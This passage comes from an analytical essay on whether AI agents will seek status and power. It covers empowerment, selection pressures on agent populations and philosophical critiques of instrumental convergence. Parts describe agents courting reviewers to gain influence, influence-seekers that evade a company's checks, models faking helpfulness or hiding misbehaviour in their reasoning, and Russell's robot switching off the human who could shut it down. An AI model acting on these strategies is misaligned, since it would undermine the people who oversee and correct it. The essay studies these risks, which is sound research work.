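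A follower who obeys half the time adds nothing to the agent's control, because its behaviour is unrelated to the command. But a follower who always does the opposite adds a full bit, as much as a perfectly obedient one, because the agent can say no when it wants yes. So a follower who always disobeys is worth more than one who tries to obey and fails one time in ten.

A colleague's helpfulness doesn't by itself raise the agent's empowerment. Suppose one colleague reviews the agent's code 90% of the time when asked to, and 10% of the time when asked not to. Another always reviews it when asked to, and half the time when asked not to. The second colleague does more reviews in either case, but adds only about 0.32 bits of empowerment, compared with 0.53 for the first. A third colleague who reviews everything, whatever the agent says, adds nothing through its own behaviour. Its reviews could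 still raise the agent's empowerment indirectly, if they let the agent release fixes it otherwise couldn't.

An agent that maximises empowerment therefore values others for responding predictably to what it does, whether or not they wish it well. A colleague who obeys from fear is as useful to it as an equally reliable one who obeys from respect. If threats produce more reliable obedience than a good reputation, the agent should prefer dominance to prestige, at least until the others find a way to resist.

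An agent can also gain more control by commanding followers separately than by giving them all the same command. Ten followers who each obey a separate command 90% of the time add about 5.3 bits between them, which is equivalent to multiplying the number of states the agent can reach by about 40. If they all receive the same yes-or-no command, they add at most one bit, however many followers there are. Such an agent would rather direct a few colleagues individually than lead a crowd that can only act together. This aim is narrower than seeking status in the ordinary sense, which usually rises with the number of followers.

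Learning about followers can be as valuable as gaining more of them. Suppose a follower obeys when in a good mood and does the opposite when in a bad one, and the two moods are equally common. If the agent cannot tell which mood the follower is in, it has no control over the follower. If it can, it has one full bit of control, because it can reverse its commands when the mood is bad. Klyubin and his colleagues point out that knowing more about the state of the surroundings can increase empowerment. This gives the agent a reason to study other agents before trying to lead them.

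### Whether other agents count at all

The follower's contribution depends on the agent observing what the follower does. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment by Klyubin and colleagues that shows this. An agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle, and the researchers calculate its empowerment over five steps. If the agent can push the box and sense its position, its empowerment is higher near the box. If it can push the box but not sense it, the box makes no difference. If it can't push the box, its empowerment is lower nearby because the box is in the way, whether or not it can sense the box.

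By the same reasoning, a colleague the agent can influence and observe is an opportunity, while one it cannot influence is at best irrelevant and at worst an obstacle. If the bug-fixing agent's sensors detect only whether its tests have passed, it gains nothing from changing what its colleagues do, unless the change eventually affects the tests.

Cannell would replace the sensor readings in the formula with the future state of the world, because an agent can easily raise the original measure by finding something that sends its own actions straight back to it. This could be a mirror, or a command in a text-based world that repeats whatever the agent types. A flatterer who repeats everything the agent says would have the same effect. When the formula uses states, this kind of repetition adds less because it changes only a small part of the world. Followers who act out of the agent's sight then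 also add to the measure.

If an agent is rewarded for control and its state (the description of the world it uses) leaves out what other agents do, influencing them is valuable only when it affects something the state includes. Designers can therefore weaken the agent's interest in status by choosing which variables to include, unless controlling those variables depends on other agents.

Channel capacity counts every possible sequence of actions, including those the agent could never work out. Cannell points out that anybody could take control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by sending certain fairly short strings of characters over the internet. The simple version of the measure therefore counts that money as already within everybody's reach. There may likewise be some message that would persuade a given stranger to do almost anything. An agent that counted this message would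 think it already had influence over the stranger and would see no need to earn any. Cannell's solution is to count only the actions that the agent could realistically come up with. Earned deference then becomes valuable again, because a follower responds to a plain request, which the agent can easily think of.

Empowerment also depends on the agent's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. In the grid, the box has no effect on an agent's empowerment if the agent can't reach it within that number of steps. Similarly, a follower who needs five steps to carry out a command adds nothing to the empowerment of an agent that looks three steps ahead.

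A horizon that is too long can also remove the incentive. If an agent looks 100 steps ahead in a small maze, it can get from any square to any other, so every square has the same empowerment. Salge and his colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent with unlimited power and knowledge has no reason to prefer one situation to another. Similarly, if an agent could win over the follower at any point and still have time to command it, it would gain no empowerment by doing so early. The incentive to gain status early is strongest when the horizon is long enough to include what followers do but too short to recruit them later, or when the chance to recruit them may disappear.

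### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Empowerment and POWER rank the two sides of the gatekeeper's door the same way, but POWER is an average over possible goals, while empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting and doesn't involve goals.

Empowerment and POWER can therefore assign different values to a follower whose obedience is useless. Suppose a follower will put on a red hat or a blue one on command. This adds one bit of empowerment, but it adds nothing to POWER if none of the goals in the distribution depends on the colour of hats. Klyubin and colleagues accept this consequence in a similar case, where an agent lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash were useless. An agent that maximises empowerment could thus seek deference it has no other use for, while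 an agent preparing for many possible goals would want only followers who could help with at least one of them.

The measures also give different results when help is unreliable. Suppose an agent can work alone and reach either of two outcomes with certainty, or ask a colleague for one of three other outcomes. The colleague produces the requested outcome 80% of the time, and otherwise produces one of the remaining two at random. We draw the rewards as in the door example.

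Working alone gives the agent a POWER of 2/3, or about 0.667. With the colleague, the best of the three outcomes has an expected reward of 3/4 and the other two average 3/8, so the agent's POWER is 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 3/8 = 0.675, which is slightly higher. But relying on the colleague lowers its empowerment from one bit to about 0.66 bits. An agent maximising POWER would therefore ask the colleague, while one maximising empowerment would work alone.

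The colleague must be about 78% reliable to be the better choice when measured by POWER, and about 90% reliable when measured by empowerment. An agent with ordinary goals can tolerate a helper who sometimes does the wrong thing, because the wrong outcome often still has some value. For an agent that maximises control, every unpredictable response is a loss, so it would have more reason to avoid unreliable colleagues and to make them obey.

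### How a drive for status could arise

Cannell writes that human drives for power, status and curiosity can all be derived from empowerment. Steven Byrnes, who also writes about AI safety and neuroscience, replied in the comments that this could mean two things. People might be born wanting empowerment and then learn from experience that status is a good way to get it. Or they might be born wanting status itself, because status tended to empower their ancestors and so helped them to leave descendants. Byrnes accepted only the second explanation, arguing that people and animals do things out of curiosity or for fun long before they could know that this will increase their empowerment.

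Cannell at first mostly agreed, because he thought empowerment is too complex to calculate exactly and brains need an efficient approximation from early in life. He made an exception for things like money, whose usefulness people learn fairly quickly. But in the replies that Byrnes included in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Cannell says that the drive for status is not truly innate and that children learn it very early. An infant doesn't know how to control its own limbs, but a general drive for control leads it to find out. Much of what happens to the infant also depends on what its parents believe, so Cannell expects the same drive to lead it to try to control those beliefs.

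Byrnes's post, to which Cannell was replying, argues that infants cannot realistically work out which actions will empower them, and that adults often don't either. For example, someone who is quick to take revenge may become more empowered because their reputation stops others from causing trouble, but that isn't why they take revenge, and they may never realise it has this benefit. Byrnes agrees that people learn to value some things, such as money, because they are useful. He thinks it is worth asking whether status is one of them, but strongly believes that it isn't. He also objects that calling the status drive an approximation to empowerment explains almost nothing about what the drive is or how the brain produces it. In a later essay, *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes innate drives as parts of a reward function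 in the brain and refers to his work on an "Approval Reward", which he connects with status-seeking.

The behavioural empowerment hypothesis cannot settle this dispute, because an animal could act as if it were maximising empowerment in either case. The two accounts differ in what they predict when status stops bringing control. If people learn to value status only as a means to control, they should eventually lose interest in a title that carries no authority, whereas people born with a desire for status might still want it. Many people seem to care about honours that bring them little power, which fits Byrnes's account better, though a learned habit could also outlast its usefulness.

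The prediction that AI agents will seek status relies on the account in which an agent learns that status is a means to control. AI agents don't inherit human genes, so they wouldn't inherit a desire for status that evolution built into people. On the learning account, an agent rewarded for control, with no special interest in others, will discover that their deference extends its control. This could be true even if Byrnes is right about people, since a capable AI agent might work out consequences that an infant cannot. If Cannell is right about infants, they would be an example of a general learning process producing status-seeking without a special drive for it.

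Byrnes's preferred account could also apply to AI agents, but only if some process selected among them as natural selection did among chimpanzees. That process would have to keep agents that happened to seek influence and remove those that did not, whether or not the agents could work out why influence was useful.

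## The case that competition selects agents that seek influence

This kind of process can work without genes. Suppose the payment company runs a hundred bug-fixing agents whose instructions differ slightly, and every month its managers drop the agents with the worst records and copy those with the best. One agent's instructions happen to make it thank reviewers, review their work in return and send the managers cheerful reports. Reviewers approve its fixes sooner, its record improves, and the managers copy it. After a few years, most of the company's agents might try to win over reviewers and managers.

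Here the managers' choices replace the planning that the convergence thesis relies on. The argument only requires that agents with more influence over the people and systems that judge them tend to be copied more.

### What selection requires

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will spread agents that deceive people and gain power. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness).

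Hendrycks thinks AI agents will easily meet all three. Users adapt agents to different jobs, so agents vary. Developers usually build new systems by copying or modifying old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse data and designs that worked before. Customers adopt some systems more widely than others.

These conditions tell us that some traits will spread, but not which ones. For that, Hendrycks refers to the Price equation, which gives the change in a trait's average from one round to the next:

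Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is how strongly an agent shows the trait, w is how many copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies. The first term measures selection and is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes during copying, for example if whoever rewrites the agents' instructions tends to make every version friendlier.

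Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect the first term to be positive for influence. An agent with more influence and resources is better at achieving its owner's goals, so the owner has a reason to keep it. The agent may also persuade or pressure people to keep using it. A company is more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one that is built into its daily operations, even if neither system has any preference about surviving. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the word for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

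But accuracy and efficiency also affect which agents survive, and an agent that spends its time trying to win over reviewers may fix fewer bugs. The friendly agent gains an advantage only if it saves more time on approvals than it spends on being friendly.

### How a small advantage grows

Suppose 1% of agents seek influence, and each leaves 10% more copies per round than the others do. After n rounds, the ratio of influence-seekers to other agents is 1.1ⁿ/99. The two groups are equal in size when n is ln 99/ln 1.1, or about 48. Influence-seekers are only about 9% of the population after 24 rounds, but about 99% after 96. If the managers replace agents monthly, 48 rounds take four years. If they replace them daily, 48 rounds take less than seven weeks.

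Suppose the company introduces a check that removes 10% of the influence-seekers each round. Their relative growth factor becomes 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so their share falls, though it takes about 69 rounds to halve. If the check removes only 5%, they still spread and reach half the population after about 104 rounds. To stop them from spreading, the company must remove at least one in eleven each round.

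The check also has to avoid removing other agents. If it removes 10% of the influence-seekers but also 1% of the other agents, both groups grow at the same rate, so the influence-seekers' share stays the same. If it removes 2% of the other agents, that share grows again.

### Selection during training

Selection can begin during training, before anyone uses an agent. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) points out that machine learning searches through a huge number of policies and keeps those that score well. If some of these policies seek influence and understand the world well enough, they will score well because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Training could therefore produce an agent that performs its task as a means to influence, the reverse of what the convergence thesis describes.

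Christiano doesn't know how often the search would find such policies. He worries because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the designers intended is a narrow target. He is partly reassured because training modifies policies gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to score well. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried seriously to prevent it.

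But if both kinds of policy score equally well, training does not favour the influence-seekers. The selection term in the Price equation is zero, and the outcome depends on which kind the search happens to find. Influence-seekers would gain their advantage later, after deployment, when they could give sensible advice so that people consult them more often. Selection explains how they got through training, but this later part of Christiano's argument involves planning, because his influence-seekers understand their situation.

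### What the choosers reward

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also counts the choices of developers, consumers and regulators as selection pressures, since these choices affect which models people use, copy or ban. It warns that aggression, deception and similar traits could spread if people select systems by their performance relative to others, because one agent's loss is then another's gain.

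Ranking agents can make power over colleagues useful when a fixed standard would not. If the managers keep the top half of the agents, an agent can rise in the ranking by delaying approval of its colleagues' fixes, without fixing any more bugs itself. It would gain nothing from the delay if they kept every agent that releases 20 fixes a month. Hammond and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict.

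They also recommend studying frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's success depends on how common it is. Influence-seeking could easily work like this. Suppose influence-seekers interfere with each other, so that their 10% advantage shrinks by two percentage points for every tenth of the population they make up. The advantage disappears once they are half of all agents, and their share settles there.

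Agents built on different models can also evolve differently under the same rules. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language-model agents played a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout, while GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined.

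### An experiment with blind selection

Vallinder and Hughes told their agents about the game, so the agents could strategise. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents.

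In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote 310 tokens a round, about the average at the start, would lose 210 units each round and go bankrupt in the fifth.

When mistakes cost money, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. When tokens cost money, it fell from 37% to 10%, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" evolved. Agents that wrote less also calculated worse, so selection for short answers reduced accuracy, though nobody had intended this. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and neither they nor the model that rewrote their prompts had information about how the market paid them.

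Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that removed two agents at random each round. This leaves only the second term of the Price equation, the changes that happen during copying. Accuracy rose to 67%, which was not statistically significant, so rewriting during copying cannot by itself explain the collapse to 10%.

The result makes the story of the friendly agent more plausible. If agents that court reviewers also tend to release more fixes, managers who count only released fixes could end up selecting agents that court reviewers. But the agents in this experiment could not talk to one another, trade, or affect the rules that removed them, so they had no way to gain influence. The result is evidence that selection can change language-model agents without the agents planning anything, but it is not evidence that selection favours influence.

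### The breeder's objection

Developers can choose restrained models. Boudry and Friederich (2025) argue in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry writes that most dogs are not aggressive towards people because people put down dogs that attack humans, or at least stop them from breeding. In his view, an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and humans still control which AI systems get copied.

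Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), adds that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This seems right for a single conversation, but less so across successive models. If users prefer answers that flatter them and a developer trains the next model on those preferences, flattery spreads. Hendrycks similarly argues that training on human approval can reward a model for telling people what they already believe.

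Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry accepts this distinction, and he and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. The two sides disagree about how close we are to that situation and how reliable human breeders are. In their *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues argue that breeders can test only a system's outward behaviour, so they may miss rare and catastrophic failures. Boudry grants that this carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics.

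The dog example is less reassuring about influence than about aggression. Breeders removed dogs that bit them but had no such reason to remove dogs that were good at winning their affection. Developers who discard every model that threatens people could still favour models that make people fond of them or reliant on them. In the terms used earlier, they would have selected against dominance but not prestige.

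### Selecting for what escapes notice

Christiano answers the breeder by arguing that giving more influence to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for gaining influence. Suppose that one in a hundred of the original influence-seekers has some quirk that hides it from the company's check. The check reduces the others, but the hidden ones, at first only 0.01% of all agents, still leave 10% more copies each round. They reach half the population after about 97 rounds, roughly twice as long as influence-seekers would take without the check, and the influence-seekers that remain are the ones the check cannot detect.

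But hiding may reduce how much an agent is copied, in which case the outcome depends on how developers use the check. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population in which people reduce the copying of agents they judge to be self-directed, meaning agents that use all their resources for their own replication. In its example, these judgments are wrong 10% of the time. Helping people reduces an agent's copies by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces them by 15%, and copying itself through channels that people don't control reduces them by 20%.

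If the penalty is below about 12% of an agent's copies, openly self-directed agents spread fastest, because they lose fewer copies to the penalty than they would by helping. Between about 12% and 56%, genuinely helpful agents spread fastest. Above 56%, agents that fake helpfulness do, because the judges sometimes penalise helpful agents by mistake but never catch a faker. The range of penalties that favours genuinely helpful agents shrinks as the judges get worse, and if the judges are wrong 30% of the time, Lo and Zhao's formulas leave no such penalty. As evidence that penalties can have this effect, Lo and Zhao cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

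Lo and Zhao also find conditions under which selection favours helpful agents without any penalty. Copies of one model tend to fail together, and if people restore the most helpful systems first, helpfulness protects against these failures. This requires that people can tell which systems actually helped them and that the systems depend on people for repair. The thresholds are theoretical, and their model is about replication, which might require little influence over anyone.

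### Telling selection from planning

If most of the company's agents now court reviewers, it could test whether they are planning by moving some of them to a project where no one has to approve their fixes, and telling them so. Agents that courted reviewers to get approval should stop, while those that inherited the habit should continue, at least until several more rounds of replacement have removed it. Persistence alone would not prove selection, because a model could also have learned the habit from human writing.

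The company could therefore also replace agents at random for a while, as Pilgrim and colleagues did. The habit should then stop spreading if selection by results was the cause, apart from any drift caused by the rewriting, but it should keep spreading if individual agents were discovering that it was useful.

Records of each agent's behaviour and ancestry would also help. Under pure selection, each agent behaves much as it always did, while the mix of agents changes. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, every agent in Pilgrim and colleagues' final population descended from a single founder. By contrast, in *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents competing for contracts reflect on their results and rewrite their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Because individual agents changed, deception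 could spread without the honest agents being removed. A population can show both patterns if selection has favoured agents that are good at planning.

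## The case against expecting power-seeking by default

An agent can find influence useful and still seek very little of it. The bug-fixing agent benefits when its reviewer trusts it, but that doesn't mean it will try to control the reviewer, let alone everyone at the company. Several philosophers think that defenders of the convergence thesis are too quick to infer that agents will seek a lot of influence because some influence is useful. Some scientists go further and doubt that an intelligent machine would want to dominate others at all.

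### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for danger needs a much stronger convergence thesis than anyone has established. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
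- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit in a single sentence. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and will not sacrifice the rest for one. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that convergence scenarios tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal, and argues that intelligent systems need many values to cope with an unpredictable world.

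The usual informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, whose goals people would not want them to have, and that these agents will seek catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned. To accept the disempowerment of humanity, an agent would have to give that harm far too little weight, or value something else so highly that enough of it would outweigh the harm.

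Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping the number of dry-looking tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys for their own sake. But he thinks these mistakes are far too small to support the catastrophic claim, and many of them come from very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described a scenario in which such a computer gives everybody tumours to speed up the research, but GPT-4o refused to consider doing this. Thorstad takes the refusal as a sign that language models understand the unstated limits on a goal.

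A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task. Understanding why people object to something is also different from caring about their objections. Thorstad (2024) recognises this difference in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, but holds that anyone who expects superintelligent agents to lack moral motivation must argue for that view.

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' theorems most directly support the claim that agents will resist being switched off. This helps answer people who say we could always switch off an agent that was trying to disempower us, but it doesn't show that an agent would try to do so.

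He also questions whether counting options can predict what an agent will do. Suppose designers replace the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in the ordinary world. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same. But then we can infer little about the agent's choice from the number of states, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

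The example of the gatekeeper's door has the same problem. If two outcomes are in front of the door and six are behind it, the best outcome is behind the door for three quarters of goals. But if the agent values the six outcomes equally because they hardly differ, they count as one, and the best outcome is behind the door for only a third of goals. So we can't say how useful the gatekeeper is until we know which differences the agent cares about.

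Thorstad's last objection is that counting the ways to reshuffle an agent's rewards doesn't by itself show how the agent is likely to act. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rather rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most reshufflings favour a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. The number of reshufflings only matters if he could easily have ended up with those values, and for an AI agent that depends on its training.

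A defender of the convergence thesis can accept much of this. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney points out that Thorstad and Gallow mainly argue that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false. He adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's argument is also aimed mostly at Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent that trades reviews for approvals, or builds a reputation so that colleagues defer to it, seeks influence without threatening humanity. Thorstad grants that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. His argument therefore leaves ordinary influence-seeking quite plausible, but it implies that evidence of such behaviour is not yet evidence that agents would attempt a takeover.

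### Desires drawn at random

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Gallow asks what would follow if we took this literally and treated a superintelligent agent's desires as a random draw. He assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies the agent. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it.

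If the agent's desires are drawn this way, it is equally likely to prefer either act in any one-off decision between two acts with different expected consequences. We should therefore give even odds on whether the bug-fixing agent would rather threaten its reviewer or write a clear explanation, since it is as likely to want to avoid the threat's consequences as to want them.

Gallow also distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources or improve its own mind, since that would delay the delivery. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

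Gallow does find three biases. One favours acts that leave less to chance, when the agent has at least three acts to choose from. The value of an uncertain act is an average over many possible results, and averages are rarely extreme. A predictable act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst available. In Gallow's example, the agent chooses the most predictable of three acts about 38% of the time, the next about 33% and the least predictable about 29%.

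For example, suppose an agent can bring about either of two outcomes on its own, or ask a colleague for help, who will respond with one of six other outcomes at random. If we draw each outcome's value from the same normal distribution, asking is the best choice for about 27% of desires, and each of the other two acts is best for about 36%. If the agent knew in advance what the colleague would do, each act would be best a third of the time. Unpredictable colleagues therefore make influence only slightly less attractive.

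Another bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and choose later between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose the first. If it keeps them, it can get whichever of two results it now values more, instead of being limited to one. If we draw the values of the three possible results (either prize with its desires kept, or the first prize with them changed) independently from the same distribution, it should keep its desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the wider claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

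The last bias, towards acts that allow more choices later, matters most for influence. Gallow imagines a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. The bias is large in this game. With five equally predictable prizes, a random agent should pass up the first one 80% of the time, because one of the other four will probably suit it better. The calculation is the same as for the gatekeeper's door.

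But an agent that seeks choices may risk its own survival to get them. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. A random agent that makes a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow also notes that other agents tend to force decisions on us, so a future without people might contain fewer choices. That would give an agent a reason to keep people around, though not necessarily to leave them alone.

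The biases can also conflict. In a comment on an early draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that power-seeking plans are favoured because there are more of them, but disfavoured because they are less predictable. He had no idea which effect would be larger. Even if the net effect favoured power-seeking plans, they could still be unlikely. A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

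*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that Gallow still finds biases towards preserving desires and keeping choices open, though it concedes that their size is an open question. Another reply is that developers build agents to complete tasks rather than giving them random desires, which makes outcomes where the tasks are finished more valuable to the agent. Gallow thinks it reasonable to expect that an agent trained for a task will want to perform it, but sets this aside for the sake of argument. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), agents with broad final goals would have instrumental goals on a much larger scale, including getting other agents to do what they want through manipulation or coalitions. An agent that has to finish hundreds of different tasks is thus more likely to want its colleagues' cooperation than an agent with random desires. Gallow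 concludes that we need empirical work on what AI systems will actually want, and a modest amount of that work should be enough to show that the odds are not even.

### Power that cannot be ranked

Tarsney defends a limited version of the convergence thesis. He assumes less about an agent's goals than Gallow does: every reshuffling of its values is equally likely, no set of values is impossible, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He defines an agent as having more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

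"Wider" can be defined in more than one way. On the simplest definition, a position gives an agent more power if it offers every lottery available in the other position and some new ones. This would be true if the gatekeeper opened the door without asking for anything in return and left the agent able to do everything it could before. A random agent is then more likely to choose the open door than the shut one. On a stricter definition, the range of lotteries must expand in every direction, and any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then choose the stronger position. Extra computing time might come close to meeting this definition if it raised the agent's chance of success at anything it tried.

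These conditions are hard to meet because most real choices give up one option to gain another. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after swapping the labels of outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the position with the wider range as the other one, and more likely if the range is wider in every direction after the swap.

Many positions still can't be ranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict the choices of random agents in every case. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. For example, suppose a committee is about to pick one of four proposals at random, and an agent has time to win over only one of two members. The first has a veto and would strike out one proposal of the agent's choice, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The second is a sponsor who would raise the chance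 of one proposal of the agent's choice to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

If three of the proposals are worth 1 to the agent and one is worth 0, the veto gives it an expected value of 1, and the sponsor gives it 5/6. If only one proposal is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the veto gives it 1/3 and the sponsor 1/2. In general, the veto is better when the two middle proposals are together worth more than the best and the worst combined. An agent that likes most of the proposals therefore tends to gain more from blocking the few it dislikes, and one that likes only a few tends to gain more from promoting those. If we draw the four values independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each ally is better half the time and both give an expected value of 0.6, so knowing that the agent wants influence doesn't tell us whom it will try to influence.

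An ally can also be useless. For example, a member who can only veto spending proposals can't help an agent that cares only about hiring. Even if every agent on a network sought influence, agents with different tasks might try to win over different colleagues, and some might have no reason to win over anyone.

It is easier to predict whether an agent will seek power when it could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If the agent could dictate the committee's decision, its expected value would be 0.8 instead of 0.6, and this would be at least as good as having either ally, whatever the agent's values. If a failed attempt left it with nothing, an agent that did not yet know its values should try to take control only if the chance of success were above 75%. An agent that knew it was easy to please would do as well with the veto as with control.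 Tarsney likewise expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it are very large.

Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis may be relatively uninformative about agents of similar strength. Status matters most among such agents and hardly matters to an agent close to absolute power, so his result has limited implications for status.

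A defender can answer that a good reputation with everyone on a network is less specialised than a single ally, and so comes closer to expanding an agent's options in every direction. Tarsney's proof also assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's values. If we knew that developers mostly built agents that were hard to please, we could predict that those agents would prefer sponsors to vetoes.

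### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people fear AI because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They attributed that drive to evolution in social species, where dominance helped individuals survive and reproduce. Machines have no such history, they argued, so they would not want to dominate us unless somebody built the desire into them. This fits with Byrnes's view that people are born with a desire for status.

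In an online debate about the article, Stuart Russell replied that a machine can act against people without wanting power or hating them. He described a toy environment in which an agent earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the probability of being switched off is p and the coffee is worth 1, the agent expects a reward of 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. The best policy is therefore to press it, however small p is.

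Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. We can add this risk to Russell's example by supposing that pressing the button leads others to stop the agent with probability r. The agent should then press it only if r is smaller than p, so if there is a 1% chance that the human would have switched it off, the risk of retaliation must be below 1%. Russell's conclusion depends on the attack carrying almost no risk, which is true in his toy environment but often not in the real world. Zador also argued that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have many other ways to protect itself, such as shielding its off switch. This did not reassure Russell, because a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

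LeCun made a different objection, that the robot has no interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also treats survival as useful only while the task lasts, so it focuses on agents with broader goals. Russell's robot also has no reason to want status, because it only removes one obstacle and then returns to its errand. His example supports the claim that agents will sometimes seek power over others, but a lasting interest in rank would require many tasks or a goal that is never finished.

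LeCun thought designers would have to be remarkably incompetent to build such a robot without safeguards, and that they could correct its objective when problems appeared, much as laws and education correct people. He mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks. Russell answered that this proved his point, because the company had originally given a very powerful system the wrong objective. By then they disagreed less about what a badly designed agent would do than about how often people would build one and how quickly they would notice the problem.

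LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, and gave orangutans as an example of intelligent, non-social animals that do not try to dominate others. Turner thought LeCun claimed too much, because orangutans may show that an agent of some intelligence need not seek power, but they do not show that AI agents will resemble them. He writes in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it, given a particular environment and what we believe about the agent's objective.

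### From optimal policies to trained networks

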